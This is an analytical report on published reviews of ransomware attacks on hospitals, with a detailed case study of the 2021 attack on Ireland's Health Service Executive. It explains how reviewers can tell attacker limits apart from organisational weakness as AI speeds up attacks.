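# What hospital ransomware reviews show about resilience to AI-accelerated cyberattacks

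## How ransomware attacks on hospitals unfold and who reviews them

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Criminals use it against manufacturers, schools and city governments, and often against hospitals, which lose access to patient records, test results, imaging and sometimes telephones. After some of the largest attacks on health services, outside reviewers, auditors, regulators and official inquiries have published long accounts of what failed, known as incident reviews. These reviews are mainly meant to explain one attack and prevent the next. Now that AI helps attackers work faster and try more targets, they are also useful as the best public evidence of whether a health service fell to a capable attacker or would have fallen to almost anyone.

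### From entry to extortion

A ransomware attack runs through several attack stages, which the attacker must complete in order, starting with entry. An employee may open a malicious attachment, or the attackers may log in with a stolen or bought password. They may also exploit an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system or come in through a supplier's legitimate connection. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password (a code on a phone, for example), makes a stolen password much less useful. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's yearly account of internet crime reported to it, lists multi-factor authentication among its basic precautions, particularly for webmail, remote access and accounts that reach critical systems.

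The first computer that attackers break into usually gives them little access. It may belong to a ward clerk whose account opens a mailbox and a booking system. So the attackers look for administrator rights, which let them install software, create users and switch off protections on many machines. How far they then spread depends largely on how the network is divided. A flat network has no internal barriers, so attackers who get into one part can reach the rest, while a segmented network forces them to break through again at each boundary. Defenders also install endpoint detection and response, software on computers and servers that spots suspicious behaviour and can block it. The FBI recommends it partly because it can detect a machine making unusual connections to other machines. It does little good if nobody reads the alerts and it isn't set to block.

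Before encrypting anything, many groups copy data out of the network and look for the backups, since a victim who can restore everything has less reason to pay. The FBI therefore advises keeping copies offline or off-site, in a form that nobody can alter or delete. Attackers often time the encryption for a night or a weekend, when few technicians are at work.

The rest of this report uses two spans of time, dwell time and the response window. Dwell time runs from the attackers' first entry to discovery or encryption. The response window is shorter, running from the first usable warning until defenders can no longer stop the attack. If no tool raises an alarm until the final night, attackers can be in a network for two months and defenders can have only ten minutes to respond.

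The attackers then demand a ransom. The American Hospital Association (AHA) describes the now common "double extortion", in which criminals demand money both for the decryption key and for not publishing the stolen patient records. Some also pressure the people or firms whose data they took. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) describes the case of MIP Holdings, a South African technology company that paid to have its stolen data deleted. Some months after the attack, the same gang began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. Good backups do not protect against extortion over stolen data.

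### Ransomware for rent

Ransomware developers often leave the break-ins to others. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group builds the malicious software, runs the site that publishes stolen data and handles payments. It rents these services to affiliates, who carry out the intrusions and usually keep most of the ransom. Affiliates can also buy access to already compromised networks from brokers who specialise in selling it.

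The ten most common variants made up 56.8% of the ransomware incidents reported to the FBI in 2025, though the bureau also identified 63 new variants that year. By Coker's figures, two groups, Qilin and The Gentlemen, together claimed 699 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of the total. But a brand is a poor guide to an attacker's skill, since the same software may be used against one hospital by a patient, expert affiliate and against another by an affiliate working through a checklist. Renting also lets people use ransomware they could never write themselves, as it did well before AI could write code.

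### Why hospitals

When ransomware shuts down a hospital, there are still patients in the building and more arriving by ambulance. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, says that the gangs, which are mostly Russian-speaking, choose health care because disrupting care raises the pressure to pay (AHA, 2026). *Healthcare Cyberattacks Are Changing* (Filipek, 2026) likewise treats downtime as the new source of pressure on victims. An attack also strains neighbouring hospitals, which must take the diverted patients. Think Global Health calls this effect the "ransomware blast radius".

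Hospitals are also hard to defend. Scanners and laboratory machines often stay in service after their software stops getting security updates, and a hospital can't easily take them offline to replace them. Results, images and prescriptions have to move between departments all day, which encourages flat networks, with few internal barriers. Suppliers give attackers more ways in. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Enabled Attacks Will be a Top Concern for 2026* (2026) summarises a report that identifies both old devices and weak vendors as risks. The report comes from Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share warnings. One supplier's failure can also affect many organisations at once. Change Healthcare, which criminals attacked in February 2024, processes 15 billion health-care transactions a year. Hospitals in the United States also have less outside help, because the federal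 government scaled back some of its cyber programmes in 2025, according to the HSCC Cybersecurity Working Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Ransomware gangs probably reach hospitals partly by seeking them out and partly by chance: many affiliates take whatever access comes up, and are pleased when it turns out to be a hospital. Riggi, who stresses deliberate targeting, speaks for hospitals, and that account is kinder to his members than one that blames their weak security. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025) surveyed 292 health-care providers that ransomware had hit within a year. According to a summary in the trade magazine 24x7, their IT leaders named staff shortages and known security gaps as key contributors. Sophos sells security products, and it surveyed only victims, so its figures cannot show whether the hospitals that escaped were better staffed. The health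 sector's share of attacks does not suggest that gangs focus mainly on it. *Ransomware threats intensify in health sector* puts that share at 190 of 2,933 incidents in the last quarter of 2025, or 6.5%.

### How many attacks

The most quoted figure is the 460 ransomware complaints that the FBI attributed to health care and public health in 2025. This was the highest count for any US critical infrastructure sector, ahead of critical manufacturing with 355, and more than a fifth of all ransomware complaints from those sectors. Health organisations also reported 182 data breaches, which the American Hospital Association adds to the ransomware complaints for a total of 642 events.

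The FBI's count covers complaints and excludes victims who went directly to a field office. The losses reported with it are close to useless. Across all sectors, victims reported about $32 million in losses from 3,611 ransomware complaints, or roughly $9,000 each, while the average demand in the third quarter of 2026 was $602,400. The FBI says its loss figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and that some victims report no loss at all.

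Counts based on other sources give different totals. Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare* lists 445 attacks on hospitals, clinics and other direct care providers in 2025, almost level with 437 the year before. It also lists 191 attacks on health businesses such as medical billing firms and drug makers, up from 153. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup*, attacks on providers fell 15% from the previous quarter, to 120, while attacks on health businesses rose 35%, to 81. Coker reported that gangs claimed a record 2,627 attacks across all sectors from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and that claims against health care rose 39% in a single quarter. Coker offers AI as a possible explanation, but a count of claims can't establish that.

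Only 247 of those 2,627 victims had confirmed an attack. The true number lies somewhere between the two figures, since criminals have reasons to exaggerate and victims have reasons to keep quiet. For example, DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) reports that a group calling itself Wallstreet took credit after an outage disrupted records, imaging and emergency routing, but the hospital has confirmed neither ransomware nor data theft.

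A stricter measure counts only attacks that disrupted patient care. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports such a count by the Health Management Academy, drawn from news coverage and hospital statements. The Academy found 65 attacks in the United States: 11 in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026. Staff went back to paper in 58 of them, and hospitals diverted ambulances in 26. The Academy left out attacks on vendors and could count only disruption that became public, so the real number is higher. Still, the yearly figures have not risen with the gangs' claims, so the record quarter is not proof that attacks are disrupting more American hospitals.

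### Guadeloupe, November 2026

On the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026, staff at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people, lost the use of their computers and telephones in what first looked like a technical fault. Local radio station RCI's *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque, une cellule de crise déclenchée* (2026) lists telephones, imaging and software among the systems affected. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une « cyberattaque de grande ampleur »* (2026) reports that by Sunday morning the hospital, which was moving to a new site, had activated its *plan blanc*, the French emergency plan for hospitals.

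Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reported that the attackers had encrypted the hospital's databases. The hospital suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns, cancelled Monday's chemotherapy sessions and postponed some operations. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. Couriers carried paper between departments, and three days after the attack staff still could not open electronic records. Managers said the new building's systems had stronger protection and the disruption was easier to handle there. If their account holds up, it offers a rare comparison of two levels of defence within one hospital during the same attack.

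France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said that the attack appeared to involve ransomware and that investigators were checking whether the intruders came in through an IT supplier that had reportedly been compromised months earlier. As of Monday 23 November, the hospital had received no ransom demand, and it ruled out paying one. Nobody had established whether the attackers took any data. Prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation, but they work towards a trial and have no duty to publish a full technical account. Whether the public gets one depends on who decides to write it and what powers they have.

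### Who writes the reviews

The victim often commissions a review of the attack. The board of Ireland's health service, for example, hired an outside firm to review the 2021 attack there. A commissioned reviewer may see system logs, internal emails and contracts and can interview the technicians who were on shift, which is more access than most outsiders get. But that access depends on the client's permission, and the reviewer can't force a supplier or a former employee to answer. The client also sets the review's questions and usually decides how much to publish.

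Regulators can investigate an attack without the hospital's invitation. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office can demand documents and impose fines, and in the United States the Office for Civil Rights in the health department investigates breaches of patient data. Both focus narrowly on whether the organisation protected personal information as the law requires. An American hospital that loses its systems for weeks but no patient data may have nothing to report to the Office for Civil Rights, and the Health Management Academy found that some of the 65 care-disrupting attacks it examined do not appear on the federal breach tracker. European privacy law also treats loss of access to personal data as a breach, which gives regulators there somewhat broader grounds to investigate.

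State auditors ask about money and responsibility. Britain's National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see government departments' documents, investigated the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, which struck many English hospitals in May 2017. Auditors are good at establishing who had received warnings and who was supposed to act on them across many organisations. They tend to reveal less about what the attackers did inside any one network.

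Public inquiries are the rarest kind of review and have the strongest powers. In 2018, intruders stole the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public health-care institutions, without using ransomware. The government convened a Committee of Inquiry that could summon witnesses and documents, and the committee heard some of its evidence in private. Sworn testimony is available sooner but is much less detailed. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change Healthcare, answered questions in Congress in May 2024, less than three months after the attack on Change Healthcare. A false statement to Congress can be a crime, so plain facts given there carry weight. But the legislators had only a few minutes each and no logs, and witnesses have lawyers and choose how much detail to offer.

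### What the reviews leave out

Reviewers black out passages that would help the next attacker, often the same technical details readers need to judge how difficult the attack was. Liability also limits what becomes public. Because patients and shareholders sue after a breach, companies often have their lawyers commission the forensic work, which can keep it confidential. American regulators also commonly settle cases without an admission of fault.

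Hindsight bias is harder to correct for. A reviewer who knows how the attack ended can pick out the one alert that mattered from thousands that did not, but the staff on duty did not have that knowledge. Knowing the outcome also makes every missing security control look decisive, even though the attackers might have found a way around it.

The published cases are also unrepresentative, because they lean towards large public bodies that chose or had to publish, and towards attacks that succeeded. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes how a small-town hospital diverted critical patients in October 2026, switched to paper and began replacing its computers and network. Hospitals of that kind seldom produce a public review, and near misses seldom lead to one either. Antoniuk noted that, in the same week as the Guadeloupe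 attack, Bordeaux University Hospital found intruders after two of its email accounts began sending mass messages to staff, and that it reported no disruption to care. A detailed account of why that incident stayed small would be very useful, but probably nobody will publish one.

Reviewers have access to the victim's logs, budgets and staff, but almost never to information about the attackers' plans, working hours or rejected options. This is part of the reason a simple tally of causes across the reviews will tilt towards organisational weakness.

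## Telling attacker limits from organisational weakness

To judge whether an attack succeeded because the attackers were skilled or because the hospital was weak, reviewers need to estimate how the same hospital would have fared against better attackers, and how a better-defended hospital would have fared against the same attackers. They can't work this out just by counting the security controls the hospital lacked.

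### The counterfactual test

Suppose a hospital has lost its patient records to ransomware. If attackers with more skill, time or people would have done more damage to the same hospital, then the attackers' own limits reduced the damage. The outcome was skill-limited if the attackers didn't know how to do something that a more capable crew could have done, such as reach the backups. It was labour-limited if they knew how but ran short of time or people, in which case an extra month would have been enough.

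The reviewer then imagines the same attackers facing a better-defended hospital, for instance one with internal barriers added to its flat network. The outcome was organisation-limited if this change would have prevented most of the damage and better attackers would have gained little. Both conditions are necessary because almost every attack has some defence that would have stopped it. Showing only that a missing control would have helped therefore doesn't establish that the outcome was organisation-limited.

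The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the idea behind this reasoning, best known from the philosopher David Lewis, that a cause makes things turn out differently from how they would have without it. Security measures seldom rule out a break-in but can make one less likely, so Lewis's later version, based on probability, suits them better. It holds that an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. If multi-factor authentication would have cut the chance of a break-in from, say, 80% to 20%, its absence counts as a cause, even though the attackers might have got in anyway.

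Deciding how much better to make the attackers or the defences in a comparison takes judgement. Unlimited skill for attackers or unlimited money for hospitals would decide the outcome of almost any attack. The useful comparisons are with somewhat better attackers (such as an affiliate who had been following a checklist but now has an expert's help) and with defences the hospital could have had at the time. People will disagree about which defences those are. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) of the WannaCry outbreak in England's National Health Service (NHS) describes scanners that ran on Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. The NHS trusts that run the hospitals could not update these scanners themselves. They could have isolated them from the rest of the network, though this would have meant more manual work.

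### Simple attacks and weak defences

Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" and added that basic security practice could have prevented it. Reviewers often make these two claims together, and they are easy to confuse. An attack's simplicity depends on what the attackers did, while a defence's weakness depends on what else it would have let through. A crude phishing email can get into a well-run hospital if a clerk opens the attachment, and experts can use their best techniques on a hospital they could have entered by guessing a password.

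Skilled attackers also have little reason to use difficult methods when easy ones work. According to the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, more sophisticated attackers tend to take the path of least resistance. A simple attack therefore shows only the minimum skill of the people behind it, and they may have been capable of much more. If the hospital had closed the easy route, they might have taken a harder one.

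This possibility complicates the defender's half of the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin's shot killed the dictator, but he would have died without it. Likewise, a hospital may have both an unpatched server and a stolen password in circulation. If the hospital had patched the server, the attackers might have used the password instead. A fair test has to assume that the fallback routes were secured too, which makes it more demanding than checking controls one at a time.

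Attacker limits and organisational weakness can both shape the same failure. Suppose attackers encrypt every server on a flat network but never find the backups. The organisation would have lost less with a better-divided network and more against better attackers. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a disease has several causes. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes a model in which a set of conditions together produces a disease. Each condition is necessary to its set, but other sets can produce the same disease. A flat network and an attacker able to exploit it could belong to one such set, and removing either would prevent that set from causing the failure.

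So nobody can divide an attack into, for example, 70% hospital weakness and 30% attacker skill. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the shares of disease attributed to separate exposures, as usually calculated, can add up to more than 100%. The same applies to ransomware, since an attack might have done almost no damage if the hospital's defences had been better, or if the attacker had been less skilled.

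### Intent and luck

Attackers may do less damage than they could for reasons other than ability. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the review commissioned by the board of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), lists several ways the 2021 attack could have been worse, under a heading that mentions its "relative simplicity". Some of these, such as targeting medical devices or destroying data at scale, depend at least partly on what the attackers wanted. Another, using ransomware that spreads by itself, depends more clearly on their tools. The attackers also released a decryption key six days after the encryption, although the Irish government had refused to pay. Greater skill would not have changed that decision, so intent should be analysed separately from ability.

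Luck here means anything that would turn out differently if the same attackers tried the same hospital again. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, which was not aimed at the NHS in particular, locked 34 of England's 236 trusts out of their devices. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" that stopped it from locking any more devices. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England believed this was because those regions were hit earlier in the day, and did not think it reflected differences in security. If so, some trusts elsewhere escaped by luck, because WannaCry reached them after the kill-switch was activated.

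Before the WannaCry outbreak, the NHS's technology body had assessed security at 88 trusts, and none passed. If failing was that common, it cannot explain much about which trusts were infected. The National Audit Office also found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, although those inspectors had not focused on cybersecurity.

### Four outcomes, and an example with invented numbers

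An attacker's limits can reduce an attack's chance of success, its speed, the number of attacks, or the harm each one does. Formal risk models, such as The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, make similar distinctions. The labels apply to one of these outcomes at a time. At a hospital with no monitoring, for example, success may be organisation-limited while harm is skill-limited, because the attackers missed the backups.

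An attacker's speed matters to a hospital mainly when it lets the attacker finish before the hospital can respond. If the hospital would never have noticed the attackers, they do it no extra damage by taking one week instead of eight. But they can move on to the next hospital seven weeks sooner, so faster attacks can lead to more attacks, which a review of a single hospital will not show.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, attackers must complete three stages: entry, gaining administrator rights and spreading. Once they reach a stage, they succeed with probability 0.9 at a weak hospital and 0.3 at a hardened one. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the three probabilities. Help from AI then raises the attackers' chance at every stage to 1 at the weak hospital and doubles it to 0.6 at the hardened one.

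| | Weak hospital | Hardened hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing each stage | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of losing all three | 0.73 | 0.027 |
| Same chance with improved attackers | 1 | 0.216 |
| Relative rise | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |
| Absolute rise | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Even perfect attackers would raise the probability of a successful attack on the weak hospital by only 0.27, because attacks there were already likely to succeed. Giving that hospital the hardened hospital's defences would lower the probability by 0.70, so its losses are organisation-limited, as defined above. Greater attacker skill could raise the risk far more at the hardened hospital.

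The absolute rise, which determines how many more hospitals lose their systems, is larger at the weak hospital, but an evaluator who reports only the relative rise would conclude that AI mostly endangers well-defended hospitals. The ranking by absolute rise could change, though, because the attackers improve by different amounts in the two columns. Perfect attackers would beat the hardened hospital every time too, a rise of 0.97. If AI instead multiplied the attackers' odds at every stage by the same factor, the one that turns 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.9 would become about 0.97 and the weak hospital's overall risk would reach about 0.91. The absolute rises would then be almost equal, at 0.18 for the weak hospital and 0.19 for the hardened one. The relative rise is larger at the hardened hospital in all of these cases.

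The number of attacks can matter more than the chance that each one succeeds. A gang that attacks 100 weak hospitals can expect 73 successes. Perfect skill would raise that to 100, but attacking 200 such hospitals with no gain in skill would raise it to 146. Against 100 hardened hospitals, the gang can expect about three successes. Doubling the number of attacks would raise that to about five, while doubling the chance of success at each stage would raise it to about 22. With these numbers, saving labour to launch more attacks helps a gang more than greater skill does against weak hospitals, but less against hardened ones.

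### Hard cases

Suppose security software raises an alert on Monday, nobody reads it, and the attackers encrypt everything on Friday. Stealthier attackers would have avoided the alert, but the result would have been the same. A hospital with someone on duty to read the alert would have had four days to act. The attack's success was therefore organisation-limited, but that may change once the hospital improves. If it hires staff who read every alert within a day, attackers who need four days will probably fail, but those who need three hours may still succeed, so speed becomes an advantage. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, warns that minor-looking alerts can now become major compromises very quickly.

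Failure to install a patch released the day before an attack is harder to classify, and blaming the hospital for it seems unfair. In June 2026 the US cyber defence agency gave federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers use AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Previous deadlines for flaws that attackers were already exploiting were mostly 14 to 21 days (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). A hospital that met the three-day deadline could still have been exposed on the day of the attack. WannaCry was easier to classify, because it struck eight weeks after the NHS's technology body had first told trusts to install the patch.

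Even if no hospital could realistically have patched the entry route in time, one with strong internal barriers might have lost one server instead of all of them. So the extent of the harm may still have depended on organisational weakness.

The test as stated misses how attackers' skill limits the number of attacks. These attackers got in, so more skill would not have helped them at entry, but less capable attackers would probably have arrived after the hospital had patched. If few criminals can exploit a flaw that fast, skill limits how many such attacks occur, and AI that brings ordinary affiliates up to that speed would remove the limit. Exploitation was getting faster long before the latest models. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's figure for the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned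 negative, which means that exploitation now comes, on average, before the patch.

Suppose an affiliate buys a working password from another criminal and logs in. The affiliate needed no skill to get in, but the seller may have needed a lot, so the test works best if "the attacker" includes everyone whose work went into the attack. If the hospital had no multi-factor authentication, entry was organisation-limited, because better attackers would have gained nothing at this stage and a second login check would probably have stopped these ones. The number of such attacks still depends on how many passwords sellers can collect, which may be limited by labour.

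Criminals can also speed up attacks by cooperating more closely. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Those who gain access increasingly install the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection. A hospital now has almost no time to shut out the first intruder before the second group takes over. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence that the attackers were highly skilled or had help from AI.

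### What a review can establish

A serious objection to the whole test is that a review covers a single attack, which nobody can rerun with different attackers. Sidney Dekker, who writes about accident investigation, warns in *They Should Have …* that phrases such as "they could have" and "if only they had" lead away from understanding why people acted as they did.

Lawyers keep the records confidential, and the records may also lack detail. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers who direct the response to a breach often advise technicians not to write down remediation steps or produce formal reports.

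These are good reasons to distrust a confident claim that one missing control decided an attack. Comparisons within a review are more reliable, especially when the same attackers met different defences. PwC reports that one Irish hospital and the Department of Health stopped an attack on their own networks the day before the attackers encrypted the HSE's systems. This is close to testing the same attacker against weaker and stronger defences, although the attackers may have put less effort into those two targets. WannaCry is a closer test in one respect, because the same software struck everywhere, but the kill-switch left some trusts exposed for less time than others.

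Warnings written before an attack are valuable because hindsight cannot have shaped them. They can show that a weakness existed and that someone knew of it, but not that fixing it would have been enough to stop the attack. Reviewers can also learn about the attackers from logs. If the attackers failed with one method and succeeded with another, their range of skills mattered. If they were idle for several days, they might have been short of staff, but they might equally have been waiting for a weekend.

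Where the logs contain little about the attackers, a reviewer can still ask how much more they could have gained. If they already had administrator rights across the whole network, greater skill could not have given them more access at that stage. The argument is weaker for harm, because even a nationwide shutdown can get worse. PwC thought it highly likely that Ireland's recovery would have taken considerably longer without the attackers' decryption key.

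## Missed warnings in Ireland's health service in 2021

The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) in May 2021 is a good case for this kind of test because several organisations faced the same attackers in the same week, with different results. The HSE provides or funds the country's public health services, with about 130,000 staff, 4,000 locations and 54 acute hospitals. It runs some of those hospitals itself, while others, known as voluntary hospitals, are independent bodies with state funding and their own IT teams. Both kinds connect to a shared National Healthcare Network. PwC refers to most of the hospitals by letter.

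### Eight weeks in the network

On 16 March 2021 an HSE employee received an email with a malicious Excel file attached, and opened the file two days later. The employee had already received emails with the same subject line four times since December, and none had led to an infection. The antivirus software's list of known threats on the computer had not been updated in more than a year.

On 23 March the attackers made sure they would keep their access if the computer restarted. On 31 March the antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but the HSE had set it only to monitor, so it did not block them. Investigators later found no significant activity by the attackers between 1 April and 6 May. The investigators were from Mandiant, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

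The attackers became active again on Friday 7 May. They explored the network, began using accounts with administrator rights and broke into the HSE's servers for the first time. The antivirus software flagged one of the two tools on six servers that day. Between 8 and 12 May the attackers got into six voluntary hospitals and one run by the HSE, one or two a day. They also got into the Department of Health, a separate organisation whose network was linked to the HSE's. On 12 and 13 May they looked through folders, bundled files into archives and visited a file-sharing website.

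At about 01:00 on Friday 14 May, the attackers set off the ransomware at the HSE and six of the seven hospitals. The first reports reached the HSE's service desk at 02:50. On a call at 05:10, technical staff decided to cut all of the national network's internal and external connections.

The investigators found signs of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. The true number was higher, because staff had already restored or rebuilt some machines. HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the IT environment, and *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing from the US health department, repeats that figure. But the HSE managed more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices, so 80% can't be a share of machines unless the investigators missed most of the encrypted ones. The figure may refer to services or applications.

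The attackers were in the HSE's systems for 57 days. The Comptroller and Auditor General compares this with an average of 207 days to identify a data breach, taken from an IBM study. The comparison makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the HSE discovered the intrusion only when the attackers encrypted its files.

How long the HSE had to respond depends on which warning counts as usable. It had 44 days from the alert on the first computer, about six and a half days from the alerts on the six servers, and little more than a day from the evening of 12 May, when Hospital A contacted it.

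### The same attackers, four defenders

Hospital A, Hospital C, the Department of Health and the HSE all received a warning before the encryption began.

| | First known intrusion | First warning | Response before encryption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 18 March | 31 March | Scanned some servers, asked for restarts | Widespread encryption |
| Hospital C | 10 May | 10 May | Asked its security supplier for advice | Encryption |
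| Hospital A | 11 May | By 12 May | Hired responders, reset 4,500 passwords | Stopped the ransomware |
| Department of Health | 11 May | 13 May | Hired responders, installed endpoint detection | Blocked most encryption |

Hospital C, a specialist hospital, noticed suspicious activity on a domain controller, a server that checks logins across a network. On Monday 10 May its staff asked their security supplier whether they should worry. The supplier replied that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat and that "the risk is low here". In fact the software had detected the malicious files on two systems but failed to quarantine them. The hospital did not investigate further.

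The Comptroller and Auditor General identifies Hospital A as Beaumont Hospital, in Dublin. The hospital's antivirus software deleted malware on several systems, which the HSE's software was not set to do. Even though the malware had been deleted, the hospital treated the alerts as signs of an intrusion. On 12 May it called in incident responders, who helped it use a security tool it already had. It also reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, tightened its firewall and asked the HSE about two network addresses connected with the activity.

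On 13 May, the monitoring company Sophos found two pieces of malware at the Department of Health. The Department contacted the National Cyber Security Centre, hired the firm Grant Thornton, and then installed endpoint detection and response software on most of its systems. When the ransomware ran, this software blocked it on the vast majority of machines, including the most important servers.

The HSE's security supplier emailed on 12 May about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan, which the HSE ran. The next day the supplier wrote again about threats on at least 16 systems that nobody had dealt with since 7 May, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. That same day, HSE staff traced the two addresses from Hospital A to the HSE's own servers, but still decided that Hospital A was the source of the threat and the HSE its target. They emailed this conclusion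 at 12:47, about 12 hours before the encryption.

The mistake was understandable, because an attack could have travelled in either direction between the two organisations. But the supplier's emails showed that the attackers were already on the HSE's servers, and nobody connected those emails with the hospital's message. The HSE also did not use its contract for outside help in a critical incident. PwC attributes the failure to a shortage of expertise and the lack of a procedure for judging alerts.

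The two organisations that defended themselves successfully had both brought in people whose job was to look for intruders. Hospital C and the HSE relied on their own IT staff and on companies that supplied or monitored their antivirus software. Hospitals A and C are the most similar, since both were voluntary hospitals that sought outside advice within about a day of the break-in. Hospital C might also have escaped if it had asked a different company or received a different answer.

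### Why this was not a controlled experiment

The attackers had been in the HSE's network for eight weeks and on its servers for a week, but had been in Hospital A and the Department for only two or three days. The difference in results may be partly due to how firmly they had established themselves in each place.

The organisations also differed before the attack. Hospital A already had a useful security tool, and it had found a way to run the national medical imaging system on Windows 10 when much of the health service was still on Windows 7. That suggests a more capable IT team, which would probably have done better in other ways too. The Department had a monitoring company that recognised the malware and alerted it. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of good decisions in the final days from that of earlier investment.

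The HSE's size also matters. A hospital can reset 4,500 passwords in a day, but the HSE would have had to do something similar for a service with 130,000 staff. A much larger organisation should also have had more specialists, though.

The evidence is also uneven. The attack on the Department was outside the scope of PwC's review, and PwC's account of the response there draws on an interview with the National Cyber Security Centre. PwC relied on the investigators' findings about the HSE without repeating their forensic work. The attackers had encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, so nobody could reconstruct which alerts it had received. Hospital A stopped the ransomware but may not have prevented data theft. The attackers opened files there and may have tried to send some out, and the investigators listed the hospital among the organisations whose data had been exposed.

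Even so, the comparison shows that health organisations with ordinary commercial help could stop these attackers when they used these methods, but not how often the same response would work.

### A known weakness

The HSE had no single person in charge of cybersecurity at executive or management level. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time security staff. Two were students, and most came from general IT. Its most senior security specialist was busy checking the new COVID-19 vaccination system. That system ran in the cloud, apart from the HSE's network, and the attackers did not encrypt it, though they may never have tried to reach it.

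The wider IT department had about 350 staff for more than 70,000 devices. Shortly before the attack, the HSE had approved hiring 300 more people. One employee told PwC that asking for new security tools or procedures was "a war of attrition".

More than 30,000 workstations ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020 except for customers with extended support. The HSE kept it partly because the imaging system needed an upgrade before it could officially run on anything newer. None of the attack steps that PwC describes depended on Windows 7. The number of old machines, probably the most quoted figure from the review, is better evidence of how slowly the HSE fixed known problems than of how the attack succeeded.

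PwC also checked the HSE against its own list of 28 controls for preventing or detecting this kind of ransomware attack, and found high-risk gaps in 25 of them. With so many gaps, one more control probably wouldn't have been enough, and it is hard to tell which gaps mattered. PwC also chose the list and scored the HSE after the attack, when it knew how the attackers had behaved.

Warnings from before the attack avoid that problem. In 2018 the HSE's internal auditors found imaging servers running software that its supplier had stopped supporting in 2015. In 2019 they found more unsupported servers and no standard approach to backups, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. The board's audit and risk committee received cybersecurity briefings in February 2020 and March 2021, the month the employee opened the attachment.

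At the time of the attack, the HSE's risk register scored cybersecurity at 16 out of 25, based on a "major" impact and a "likely" rating, which stood for a probability of 75%. The entry covered cyber risk in general and gave no timeframe, so it was not a forecast of this attack. The score stayed the same after the board received a detailed briefing on ransomware and other threats in November 2020. Managers had revised their plan for reducing the risk that autumn, but PwC found that the actions they completed before the attack made no material difference. It also found that nobody had fully explained to the board how exposed the HSE was.

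These records show that the HSE knew it was vulnerable, but not that it could have fixed the problem by May 2021. The pandemic had delayed some of the work, and the HSE had no authority to impose security standards on the voluntary hospitals connected to its network.

### What the flat network did

The National Healthcare Network was mostly flat, with few internal barriers, because staff needed to reach shared systems easily. Many organisations had also set up "domain trusts", under which one network accepts logins that another has checked. A doctor in a voluntary hospital could log in there and open national records held by the HSE without logging in again. Attackers with stolen administrator accounts could move between networks in much the same way. PwC lists 26 compromised accounts with administrator rights over an entire domain, which is a group of computers and users under common control.

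This made the HSE and the hospitals depend on each other for security, although the HSE could not command the hospitals. In PwC's view, it also left the HSE no realistic way to isolate only the affected parts during the attack. Staff therefore shut everything down, including systems that the attackers had not touched. Some voluntary hospitals whose own computers were mostly unharmed still lost access to national records and images.

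But Hospital A and the Department also had trusted connections to the HSE, so the flat network does not explain why the ransomware succeeded in some organisations and failed in others. It helps explain why the attackers could reach so many organisations, but monitoring and response explain more of the difference in outcomes.

The network was not the attackers' only way into the hospitals. At Hospital A they tried and failed many times to log in, then probably exploited a known flaw that the hospital had not patched. They used the same flaw to enter Hospital B. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and a patch had been widely publicised. The most successful hospital in the comparison had therefore made a serious mistake of its own, but it recovered because it noticed the intruders.

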